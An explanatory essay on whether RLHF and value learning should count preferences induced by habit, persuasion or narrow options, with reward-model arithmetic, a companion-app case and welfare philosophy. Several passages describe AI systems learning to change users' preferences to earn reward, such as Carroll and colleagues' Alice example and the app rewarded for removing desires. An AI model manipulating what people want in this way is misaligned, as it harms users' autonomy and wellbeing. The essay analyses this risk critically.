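# How value learning should treat preferences induced by training or persuasion

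## What an induced preference is, and how feedback becomes an objective

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to give a system its goals by inferring them from what people choose, what they say they want, or how they rate the system's work. The best-known method for language models, the systems behind chatbots, asks people which of two answers they prefer and then trains the model to produce answers of the preferred kind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing techniques represent a person's preferences by one fixed function, although preferences change and the AI system may help change them.

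Some of the preferences in the data exist only because of a habit, an advertisement, a training course for raters, a lack of alternatives, or the AI system itself. Designers can count these preferences like any others, give them less weight, or try to reconstruct what people would have preferred without these influences. The choice affects what the trained system does.

### Preferences and their causes

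Philosophers and economists use "preference" to mean an agent's comparative evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives its form as "Agent A prefers X to Y", so it is neither a belief about the facts nor a claim that X is better than Y for everyone. A preference also differs from a choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, but economists have mostly not gone that far. A woman who spends Friday evening with a chatbot because her friends are busy may still prefer her friends, but a training dataset holds only choices and ratings.

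An *induced preference* is one produced by an identifiable influence, such as training, persuasion or narrow options, that the person would either drop once the influence ended or never have held without it. For example, a craving for crisps may last only as long as the advert that prompted it, whereas a love of chess taught by a grandfather can last fifty years after the lessons end but would never have existed without them.

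An *endorsed preference* is one the person approves of having when they consider it and how they came to have it. This approval is a preference about a preference. The philosopher Elijah Millgram imagines a car salesman who makes himself like his brand's useless extras in order to do his job well. When he loses the job, the dealer offers him a car with all of them fitted. He remembers how he came to like them and decides not to act on that preference.

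Induced preferences have at least four sources, which raise different worries. Habituation and education are the slowest. Economists have modelled how past consumption shapes present taste and how parents pass preferences on to children. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a survey of the view that a good life consists in getting what one wants, repeats James Griffin's example of an acquired taste. Giving Griffin caviar now would not benefit him unless it were part of training his palate.

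Persuasion can change a preference with or without changing a belief. Someone who learns that fluoride prevents cavities comes to prefer fluoride toothpaste, and may well abandon the preference if she stops believing the claim. A jingle may change what she likes without giving her any new belief. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that even addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing reflect changes in information, prices and income, while underlying tastes stay the same. If they were right, hardly any basic preference would be induced, and the problem would reduce to correcting mistaken beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that models of belief change can represent every change of preference. Growing up seems a clear counterexample, since children lose interest in their favourite games without anyone showing them that a belief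 was false.

A person can form an *adaptive preference* without any persuader, by fitting their wants to the narrow options they have. Heathwood notes that someone who cannot get what he wants and manages to stop wanting it is now getting everything he wants, yet his situation still looks unfortunate.

Finally, asking people for a preference can produce one. A rater comparing two summaries of a subject she has never thought about may have no view until she is asked, and then form a *constructed preference* from whatever stands out.

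Whether a preference is induced and whether its holder endorses it are separate matters. All four combinations are ordinary:

| | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| **Induced** | A woman likes Bach better than pop because her school made her sing in the choir. She is glad it did. | A man prefers a cigarette to a walk after lunch because of twenty years of smoking. He wishes he did not. |
| **Not induced** | A woman prefers shade to full sun on a hot day and sees no reason to want otherwise. | A man has preferred late nights to early mornings since childhood, with no encouragement. He would rather be a morning person. |

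The choir singer and the smoker can trace their preferences to their causes equally well, but only the smoker has a complaint. In Derek Parfit's purer version of the smoker's case, he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you can satisfy at once because he promises ample supplies. Parfit thought few people would accept.

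The preferences in the lower row also have causes. Blood sugar, hormones and age all shift what people want, and a body clock presumably explains the late nights. These preferences count as not induced because training, persuasion or restricted options did not produce them, though the border is blurred. Since every preference has a cause, merely having one cannot be the objection to an induced preference. A critic has to find fault with the particular cause or the thing preferred, or show that the holder rejects the preference. The table also leaves out the many preferences, induced or not, that people neither approve nor disapprove of because they have never stopped to consider them.

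### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, turns preferences into a training objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward from its environment, such as the score in a video game, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the environment's reward with a human overseer's comparisons of short stretches of the system's behaviour. The reasoning is that if some reward function generates the overseer's preferences, a system that satisfies those preferences should score well on that function.

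*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how RLHF is applied to language models in three steps. First, developers train a model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect human comparisons between outputs and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which predicts which outputs people prefer. Finally, they let the language model write answers, score the answers with the reward model and adjust the language model towards higher scores. RLHF is now one of several stages that follow a model's initial training, alongside methods that use problems with checkable answers. It deals with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, which is where one would expect induced preferences to matter most.

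The link between comparisons and scores is usually the *Bradley-Terry rule*. It gives each output a score r and says how often people will prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% choose A, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises a more general model of noisy choice, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β is a constant for how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry rule. Under this rule, people who disagree with the majority appear to have misread a common scale. The formula contains no term for why a rater preferred A, so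 whatever influenced the raters ends up in r.

Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair this takes one line. If k of n raters choose A, the best-fitting probability is k/n, and solving the rule for the gap gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln( k / (n − k) )

Now take an invented dataset. A hundred raters compare answers A and B, and 70 favour A. Of those 70, 30 would have chosen B but for some influence. The designer has three obvious ways to treat the 30:

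| Treatment of the 30 | For A | For B | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them | 70 | 30 | ln(70/30) = 0.85 |
| Drop them | 40 | 30 | ln(40/30) = 0.29 |
| Replace them with what the raters would have chosen | 40 | 60 | ln(40/60) = −0.41 |

RLHF moves a language model towards whichever answer scores higher rather than reproducing a 70:30 split, so the sign of the gap in scores matters a good deal. The size of the gap affects how strongly the model is pushed. Counting the 30 influenced votes or dropping them pushes it towards A, while replacing them pushes it towards B. Partial discounts also push it towards A. If each influenced vote counts for some fraction w of a vote, the gap is ln((40 + 30w)/30), which never falls below about 0.29. A designer who discounts those votes because she thinks the influence spoiled them therefore still trains the system to give answer A. To reach even a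 tie, she has to change 20 of them to B, based on a claim about what those people would have said without the influence.

The data alone do not determine which row is right. The file contains 70 votes for A and 30 for B, and it does not mark the votes that an influence changed. Even marking them would not settle the question. Suppose the influence was a short briefing that taught raters to check the arithmetic, and A has the correct sum. The 30 changed votes are then among the most careful judgements in the set, and replacing them would put a mistake back in. But the numbers would be identical if the influence was a compliment to the rater at the start of A. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their formal models of changing preferences. A different narrative around the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem sinister or welcome, so it may be impossible to determine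 the right objective from the structure alone.

### The companion app

Influencing a hundred raters' judgments of a single pair of answers matters little. It matters more when the influence comes from the system being trained and affects something people care about. For example, a woman might sign up for a companion app, a chatbot that offers friendship and conversation, which the company trains by RLHF on users' ratings. At sign-up, she would rather spend an evening with her friends than with the app. After some months, she prefers the app to seeing her friends. She rates it highly, and the company uses her ratings to train the next reward model.

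Her preference is induced if the months with the app caused it. Her ranking at sign-up is good evidence for that but does not prove it, since her friends might have moved away in the meantime. We also don't know whether she endorses the preference. She might say that the app got her through a bad winter, or she might look back and be dismayed.

Shifts of this kind do occur, on a smaller scale. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The share who would choose an AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants answered about each separately). The share choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned to personal topics and hardly changed among those assigned to impersonal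 ones. ChatGPT is not a companion app, the answers are self-reports, and most people would still choose a human at the end.

Two shorter experiments by the same team come closer to the definition of an induced preference. The team randomly assigned participants to spend five minutes messaging either an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had messaged the AI said they would pick the AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had messaged a human. Because the assignment was random, the difference suggests that for at least roughly a quarter of people, the answer depended on which partner they got. A designer with these results could not tell which people those were, and so would be in the same position as with the hundred comparisons.

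The woman's case raises two questions. One is whether satisfying her present preference benefits her. On the *preference-satisfaction account*, a person's life goes well to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. In its simplest form, the account implies that an evening with the app is good for her because she wants it. Others will look to measures of well-being instead. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. This is weak evidence that the app caused the decline, because it is a link across only two surveys and nearly two thirds of the sample was missing from the second. Even if the app did cause it, someone who holds the simple account would ask whether the measure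 of well-being tracks what these users want.

The other question is what a system learns to do when it is trained with rewards for satisfying her preference. The app can earn the same reward by getting better at giving her what she wants or by getting her to want what it already gives. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the second route with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because an objective can have an *influence incentive*, meaning that every policy that maximises it changes how the person's preferences develop.

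An answer to one question does not settle the other. Someone may think that the woman, as she now is, benefits from her evenings with the app, and still object to a training signal that rewards producing more people like her. Someone may also think that a preference is weak evidence of what is good for its holder, yet see no harm in training on it when the system cannot change it.

The main positions differ over what should count, and so they lead to different judgements of her case. Some people count preferences as they are now held and accept her ranking as it stands, in the spirit of the economist John Harsanyi, who held that the ultimate test of what is good for someone is that person's own wants. Others look to *idealised preferences*, which are what she would prefer, or would want for her actual self, with better information and reasoning. A third group considers how her preference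 formed and discounts it if it formed badly, for example through manipulation or because her other options had dwindled. A fourth group judges the app by a standard independent of her wants, such as the value of friendship itself or, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, the norms that suit an assistant's social role.

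## The case for counting preferences as people now hold them

On the preference-satisfaction account, getting what you want is good for you in itself and not getting it is bad for you, and both matter more the stronger the want. This holds even if you don't enjoy the result or know about it. One way to score a whole life, which Derek Parfit calls summative, is to add up the strengths of the satisfied wants and subtract the strengths of the unsatisfied ones. The total doesn't depend on where a want came from, so getting something that a school, an advertiser or a chatbot taught you to want counts for as much as if you had always wanted it.

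In a 1977 passage that Heathwood quotes, Harsanyi used the term *preference autonomy* for the principle that a person's own wants decide what is good for them. He excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his sum of everyone's welfare, and by a person's preferences he meant those she would have if she knew the facts and reasoned well. A purer version of the principle gives full weight to whatever people want now, without correction. A company that trains on its users' unadjusted ratings follows this version, probably without having thought about it.

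### Why a person's own wants should decide

Much of the account's appeal comes from the philosopher Peter Railton's idea that whatever is good for a person must connect with what she would find at least somewhat attractive. It is hard to believe that giving someone things she doesn't care about, and never will, benefits her. Railton added the qualification "at least if he were rational and aware", which allows some correction of the person's preferences. A defender of present wants drops this qualification, arguing that the actual person, not a better-informed version of her, has to live the life.

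The account can explain why friendship seems good for everybody, since nearly everybody wants friends. To test whether friendship is good only for those who want it or good regardless, we have to imagine someone with no interest in friends. Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that friendship would do nothing for such a person as that it would benefit him. Many people will disagree, and the disagreement matters here because months with a companion app might leave an ordinary person with almost no interest in friends.

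People also want things that will hurt them. Heathwood imagines badly wanting a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Most philosophers would count only the wants he would have if he knew the facts, but Heathwood thinks this restriction is unnecessary. Eating the pie is good for him in itself because he wants it, but it is a mistake overall because it will frustrate many other wants, such as not feeling sick and going on a hike. Similarly, the smoker's desire for a cigarette after lunch counts, but so does every later wish to climb the stairs without stopping. We can therefore count an induced preference and still advise against acting on it, provided that we also consider the person's later wants, which a user's rating at the end of a chat does not include.

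### Wants that other people taught us

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that a want cannot be urgent if someone had to contrive it. He was referring to goods that producers make and then persuade people to want, through advertising and the example of neighbours who already own them. If production creates the wants it satisfies, which Galbraith called the dependence effect, then satisfying them is a poor argument for producing more. An especially clear example would be a company whose chatbot makes people lonely for it and then relieves that loneliness.

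Friedrich Hayek argued in 1961 that learning a want from others does not show that it matters less. He said we learn to want nearly everything beyond food, shelter and sex by seeing other people enjoy it. Nobody would feel a need for literature, for example, if no one had ever produced any. If learned wants counted for less, so would almost everything we call culture.

Hayek's reply refutes the general rule that a want matters less because someone else caused it. The woman who loves Bach because her school made her sing in the choir is a counterexample, and most people could supply one from their own lives. But the reply leaves two parts of Galbraith's worry unanswered. Hayek allowed that producers influence tastes but denied that any one of them determines what people want, since each is only one influence among many. That seems fair for soap manufacturers in 1961, but it is less reassuring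 about a chatbot that talks to one woman every night for months and adjusts to what she says. Hayek also defended the worth of learned wants, while Galbraith was partly asking what anyone gains when the same firm creates a want and then satisfies it. It could be that no one gains anything, even if learned wants matter as much as any others.

### People who settle for less

Adaptive preferences have a worse reputation than learned ones, largely because Jon Elster, who introduced the term, illustrated it with the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argued that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing. A runner whose knee gives out may take up swimming and come to like it better. His options shaped the preference, but it would be strange to tell him that swimming does him less good than it seems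 to. Bruckner distinguished the swimmer from the fox by asking whether the person endorses the preference on suitable reflection. His defence therefore covers only the adaptive preferences that people endorse, not every preference they happen to have, and it leaves open what to do about people who have never reflected.

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) disputes the standard examples. Several come from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's accounts of poor women in India. Jayamma hauled bricks at a kiln, where women earned less than men for heavier work, and did not protest. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. If such women prefer the lives they have, satisfying preferences looks like a bad aim for policy.

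Baber replies that neither woman preferred her lot to a better one. Jayamma preferred a lousy job without outrage to the same job with outrage, and she would have taken a decent job if anyone had offered it. Vasanti ranked a home without beatings above a home with beatings, and either above the street, but she believed that a home without beatings was not available to her. When she found that her family would take her back, contrary to custom, she left.

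Baber's evidence is mostly how people act when a better option appears. In Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water began to protest after a government programme reached them. Nussbaum thought the programme had challenged entrenched preferences, but Baber thinks the women had wanted clean water all along and had now learned that they might get it. She contrasts them with the hostages of the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, one of whom begged to be allowed to leave with the robbers. The hostages' preferences had changed, so they were not eager to escape when they had the chance.

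The village evidence fits Baber's reading, but it also fits the possibility that people came to want clean water only when they had a real chance of getting it. She does establish that silence is poor evidence of contentment. Her argument also supports present preferences less than it first seems to, because she says in a footnote that she means informed preferences.

Baber's point is a problem for anyone who trains on choices. Vasanti's decision to stay would be recorded as the comparison "marriage preferred to no marriage", with no mention of the street. A designer who wants to give her preferences full weight should not give that entry full weight, because it omits the preference that mattered most to her.

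Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, defends a theory of welfare based on people's actual attitudes. He argues that it can explain why the welfare of people who have adapted to oppression depends on more than getting what they have adapted to. Jayamma presumably still liked rest and good food, and the kiln gave her little of either, so we can count her resignation among her attitudes and still conclude that she was badly off.

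### Who gets to do the discounting

Suppose the company behind the companion app decides that the woman's ratings reflect months of influence and gives them half weight. Someone there has judged that she does not want what she says she wants, or that she ought not to. She did not ask for this judgement and probably will not hear of it. Even if the person who made it is kind and well read, the company has replaced her view of her life with that person's.

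People who call others' preferences defective also tend to misunderstand the people who hold them. Baber describes comfortable observers who assume they would choose destitution over a violent marriage, and so call Vasanti's preference to stay deformed. Baber says she would choose the beatings, and that many of those observers might too if they were honest. Elizabeth Barnes makes a related complaint about those who explain away disabled people's satisfaction with their lives. When someone has never lived under the conditions in question, their confidence that a preference is defective may mostly reflect how little they would like those conditions.

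The argument from respect is a strong objection to overriding people, and equally to changing them without asking. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post on moral philosophy, bases its whole case on listening to people's own attitudes instead of imposing ours, and it criticises those who alter someone's attitudes against her wishes. If the company steered the woman towards the app, honouring her new ranking respects her as she is this evening but does not excuse how the company treated her over the winter.

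### Creating a want in order to satisfy it

Parfit's example of an addictive drug is awkward for the account because it removes everything that makes ordinary addiction bad. The injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful. The morning desire for the drug is unpleasant only if it goes unmet for an hour, and the supply never fails. You spend the rest of your days as you do now. Suppose the desire has a strength of 8 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 5. Each day then adds 8 for the satisfied desire and subtracts 5 for the frustrated wish, so the summative version implies that the drug makes you better off by 3 a day.

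One simple fix is to count only the desires that people want to have, which excludes the addict's craving. But as Heathwood notes, it also excludes every desire of animals and of people who never form an opinion about their own desires, and their lives are surely not worthless.

Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would affect a person's whole life, as Parfit's drug affects the mornings. Arneson is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would replace these desires with desires only for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, but would raise his lifetime total of desire satisfaction. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* changes the new desire to a happy obsession with reading science, so that nobody can object to its content, and stipulates that he gains on every general measure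 of subjective well-being. Does the pill make his life better if he would hate to take it?

A defender of the summative version can accept that Arneson would gain from losing Sam, but add that nobody may force this on him, because overriding consent usually ends badly and destroys trust. The post accepts that these are good reasons in practice, but it asks what a rule against manipulating people is for if the manipulation would have been good for them. That objection seems right, and it suggests that the summative version is wrong to count losing Sam as a gain for Arneson.

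Still, not every attachment deserves protection. Arneson's essay, *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006), opens with Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights*, whose love for Catherine wrecks several lives, including his own, and preoccupies him long after her death. Many readers might wish he could take a pill to end that love.

**Preferences about one's life as a whole.** Parfit's own reply was to count only what he called global preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of it, instead of adding up daily desires. Most people would rather lead a life without the addiction than one with it, even though the addicted life contains more satisfied desires, so the drug does not benefit them. This reply handles the drug case well, and it also handles much everyday inducement, because an advert can make someone want crisps without changing her view of how her life should go.

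The reply that global preferences settle what is good for a person gives odd results about sacrifice. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, describes someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five strangers. All things considered, he prefers the life that ends there. On this view, dying was in his interest, and he sacrificed nothing.

Counting only global preferences also fails when the influence changes those preferences themselves. Before the pill, Arneson's global preference is for a life with Sam. Afterwards he prefers a life of reading, and he gets it. The rule gives us no way to choose between these two preferences. The woman with the companion app might likewise come to think that a quiet life with the app suits her and that friends were always hard work. Her global preference would then be as much a product of those months as her choice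 on any one evening.

Heathwood thinks that "want" has two senses and that only one bears on welfare. In the behavioural sense, you want whatever you are disposed to try to get, so you want to do anything you do voluntarily. In the sense that bears on welfare, you want what genuinely attracts you, what you look forward to with some enthusiasm. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who is longing for a country walk when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance. Gosling visits the acquaintance instead, with a sinking heart. He wants the visit in the behavioural sense because he chooses it, but only the walk attracts him.

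The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees turned off, though he gets nothing out of it. Parfit's addict seems similar, because the injection brings him no pleasure and Parfit mentions no enthusiasm for it. If only genuine attraction counts, neither man gains anything when he gets what he "wants", and giving the addict the drug is no longer a favour. The psychologist Kent Berridge has argued that wanting can occur without liking and that this helps explain addiction, so the distinction probably has some basis outside thought experiments.

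If the addict instead wakes up looking forward to the drug and loves how it feels, Heathwood accepts that he benefits, even if he wishes he were not addicted. Heathwood says that without side effects, rising doses or neglected responsibilities, the case resembles introducing someone to a new food or hobby. He explicitly counts desires even when the person did not form them autonomously. This view is consistent, and it sounds right for a harmless hobby. But it also implies that the pill is good for Arneson, because the new passion attracts him at least as much as Sam did. Heathwood's reply excludes compulsions but still counts every induced preference that the person feels as real enthusiasm, which is the kind that a skilled persuader or a well-made companion app would produce.

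Another practical problem is that, as Heathwood concedes, attraction is harder to measure than behaviour, because people don't always choose what attracts them. Time spent in an app shows what someone is disposed to do. A rating may come closer to what she liked, but treating either as a measure of attraction would be a mistake.

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is no better or worse than not having the preference. On this view, which he calls antifrustrationism, preferences make a difference only when they are frustrated, and then they make things worse. In his example, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. It is hard to see how this benefits her.

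Under antifrustrationism, neither Parfit's drug nor Arneson's new passion adds anything of value, however much the addict enjoys wanting the drug. The drug does harm if his wish to be free of it goes unmet. Antifrustrationism therefore rules out any benefit to the enthusiastic addict, whom Heathwood's distinction does not exclude, and it resolves Galbraith's question about the firm that satisfies wants it created.

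What it does not touch is the removal of wants. Take one Friday on which the woman's friends are busy. She wants to see them with a strength of 6, and she can't. Suppose the app can make her want its company with a strength of 7, or talk her out of wanting her friends, or do both. With these invented numbers, the evening scores as follows:

| What the app does | Satisfied wants minus frustrated wants | Frustrated wants only |
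|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6 | −6 |
| Makes her want the app, and provides it | +1 | −6 |
| Talks her out of wanting her friends | 0 | 0 |
| Both | +7 | 0 |

If we score evenings as Fehige would, the app gets no credit for making people want it. But it still gains 6 points by removing a desire it cannot satisfy. Training a system on this score would therefore reward it for getting people to give up such desires.

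*The Desire Machine*, a paper on the same weakness in desire theories generally, describes an extreme case in which a little neurosurgery makes you want everything that actually happens. You are delighted with the world, but you become lethargic because there is nothing you would change. Your attraction is genuine and none of your wants goes unmet, so Heathwood's restriction and Fehige's both favour having the operation. The paper's solution is to ask whether things deserve to be wanted, which means that people's wants no longer decide alone.

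Antifrustrationism also has the hard-to-accept implication that a person with a thousand satisfied wants and one frustrated one is worse off than a person who never wanted anything. It likewise implies that the choir school did its pupil no good simply by giving her a love of Bach and plenty of Bach to hear. Fehige's defender can answer that she already wanted beautiful or absorbing things in her life, and that Bach met this older want. That is a decent answer, but the company could also say that it met an older want for companionship.

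*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* proposes to block the removal of wants by counting erased attachments as frustrated and not letting the satisfaction of new ones make up the whole loss. Under this proposal, Arneson loses by taking the pill, and the woman loses if the app talks her out of her attachment to her friends. But this remedy counts wants she no longer has, so it abandons the rule that her preferences as she now holds them should decide.

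### The woman's evenings with the app

Anyone who wants to count the woman's present preference should first check that she has it. If she opens the app on evenings when her friends are busy, she may be settling for the best option available, as Jayamma did, and would drop it if they called. If she opens it the way Quinn's man turns on radios, Heathwood would give the evening no weight. We would learn more about either possibility by offering her an evening with her friends and asking what she looks forward to than by looking at her usage.

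Suppose her friends are free, but she gladly stays in with the app. On the preference-satisfaction account, the evening is good for her, and the arguments above don't justify the company in discounting her rating because of how she came to prefer the app. Hayek's reply rules out discounting it merely because someone taught her to want this, and giving it half weight would substitute a stranger's opinion for hers.

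That verdict is only about serving her tonight, so the company gets no credit for having made her like this. To claim that as a benefit, the company would have to assume that creating a want and satisfying it leaves a person better off. Preference autonomy does not justify this assumption, since going by people's wants does not require creating new ones. Parfit's drug and Kate's red tree are good reasons to doubt it. However, a reward model cannot separate serving her wants from reshaping them, because both can earn high ratings. Giving her current preferences full weight is therefore a reasonable rule for a company choosing what to offer her, but a much weaker one for training a system that can change what she wants.

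If she no longer misses her friends, her present preferences contain no sign of a loss. Anyone who thinks she has lost something has to point to what she wanted when she signed up, what she would want on reflection, or what friendship is worth whether or not she wants it.

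## The case for counting what people would want on reflection

Even if the woman no longer misses her friends, she might miss them if she knew a little more and thought about it calmly. According to idealising theories of welfare, what she would then want determines what is good for her. These idealised preferences may differ from any she has expressed, but they are still supposed to be hers.

In the example of the hundred raters, a designer who accepts such a theory would replace each of the 30 influenced votes with what that rater would have chosen with better information and reasoning. This can turn the system away from answer A, so the system's answer can depend on how she finds out what the raters would have chosen.

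### Three ways to idealise

Harsanyi combined preference autonomy with a correction for mistaken preferences. In a 1977 essay, reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he separated *manifest preferences* from *true preferences*. A person's manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi agreed that people sometimes want what is bad for them, but he thought this could only mean that what they are now trying to get conflicts with their own deeper preferences.

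His later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) gives an example. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which does not work against his type of pneumonia, while medicine A does. Ron wants to get well and is merely wrong about how, so we can see that his informed preference is for A without a theory of the good life.

Addiction is a harder case. If an addict thinks carefully about the facts and decides that he would be better off without the drug, Harsanyi counts that as his informed preference, even if he keeps giving in. An addict might also decide the opposite, and Harsanyi says we have to accept that too. He applies the same reasoning to dying patients who risk becoming addicted to painkillers. Most will want the drugs, but Freud refused strong ones because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly. Harsanyi also sets aside preferences he calls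 spurious, such as a compulsion to keep washing one's hands, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable.

An induced preference fails Harsanyi's test if it depends on a mistake or a passing mood. If an advert persuades a man that a tonic cures baldness, he will stop wanting the tonic when he stops believing the claim. If a jingle makes him like crisps without teaching him anything false, that preference is harder to rule out, because he has no mistake to correct.

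Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) offers a test that can screen out a preference created by the jingle. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. Repetition matters because many desires come from association rather than belief. Harsanyi describes how we may dislike a man because his accent reminds us of a bad teacher. Being told once that the man has no connection to the teacher might not help, but recalling it every time he speaks probably would. Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) retells an example in which a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles should ask himself whether he would prefer the new post after this therapy.

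To apply the test to the crisps, the man would recall, each time the craving came, that a jingle had prompted it and that the last packet was disappointing. If the craving faded, he could dismiss it. Brandt also required that any change in desire come from the facts alone, without the influence of anyone's prestige, loaded language or rewards.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on his theory, objects that the therapy separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational from irrational ones. The objection has some force. A desire may survive the therapy because the person sees that its object is worth having, or because someone instilled it so early and so thoroughly that no information shifts it. Vivid exposure can also destroy a sensible desire. Someone who watches twenty videos of plane crashes may lose her wish to fly to Lisbon, although she already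 knew that planes occasionally crash.

Railton's version corrects a different fault, which is that what a fully informed person would want for himself may not be good for him as he actually is. A fully informed Griffin might love caviar, but serving it to the actual Griffin, who doesn't like it, does him no good. Railton therefore asks what a person "would want himself to want, or to pursue" (quoted in Loeb 1995) if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, although he knows how unappealing Lonnie will find them.

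The informed self need not share any of the actual person's wants. Lonnie-Plus has no wish to learn anything, because he already knows everything, but he may well want Lonnie to learn more. Railton's question is the most flexible of the three for filtering induced preferences, because an informed self can recommend dropping a preference, keeping it, or keeping it for now when losing it suddenly would hurt.

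The versions also differ in how much the person has to know. Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt requires only established facts, whereas Railton requires full information. Brandt's requirement is easier to meet, but, as Loeb complained, it makes a person's good depend on the science of her day. For example, a Victorian's desire to smoke might have passed Brandt's test while his great-grandson's would fail it, even though cigarettes did both the same harm.

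### Why correct a person's wants at all

The view appeals to people who don't want to say that Ron benefits from the wrong medicine, but also don't want a committee to decide what is good for him. Idealising lets them call a want mistaken by the person's own standards. People often judge their own wants this way, as when someone says she would never have taken the flat if she had known about the trains.

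Counting what people would want on reflection also explains why some induced preferences seem fine. The woman who loves Bach would presumably still love his music even if she knew exactly how her school trained her taste. Each of the three tests removes an induced preference only when that preference depends on something that information or careful thought would change.

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that wants determine value should correct those wants. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a forum summary of the debate, quotes his comparison with a watch. We check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong, and the battery would not matter. Similarly, if wanting something makes it good for you, there seems to be no mistake for better information to correct.

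A defender can answer that people can be wrong about the things they want. Lonnie wants milk that will settle his stomach, and the milk in front of him won't. This reply works well for mistakes of fact, but less well for a pure liking, such as the craving for crisps, where the person knows what she is getting and wants it anyway. Heathwood reports that some people are suspicious of idealisers who expect information to remove every foolish or nasty desire. They suspect these idealisers of quietly assuming that the process removes desires for things that are not good to get. If so, the idealisers would need a standard of what is good that does not come from the person's wants.

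### Whether one adviser could know enough

Railton's informed self, or ideal adviser, has to know what different lives would be like for the person who might lead them. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. As Gwern reconstructs the argument, some experiences reveal things that no description conveys, so the adviser has to live each life to judge it.

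She might live the lives one after another and remember them all. But then she might start a quiet village life remembering that she had been a film star, and she would never find out what the village is like for someone who has known nothing else. Or she might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then have experienced each life without memories of the others, but she would have judged the village life as a villager and the film star's life as a film star, and those judgements could conflict. She would need another standpoint to settle the conflict, and Sobel doubts that there is one.

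Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes a related argument about authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review, it starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. An adviser who has learned what a thousand lives are like may be so changed that the original person has little reason to listen to her. In an extreme case Heathwood mentions, the adviser finds her ignorant former self pathetic and wishes her ill. We could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for the original person, but that relies on the idea of a person's good, which we set out to explain.

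Several philosophers have replied that Sobel demands too much. Gwern reports that Stephen Campbell would have the adviser compare lives in pairs and accept an accurate but imprecise ranking, as we do with ice-cream flavours. Anton Tupa argues that one can judge a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person leading it. Gwern himself answers that Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never err, a standard that nearly any moral theory would fail. One of his readers adds that if differently informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives is better, we can say that neither is better for her.

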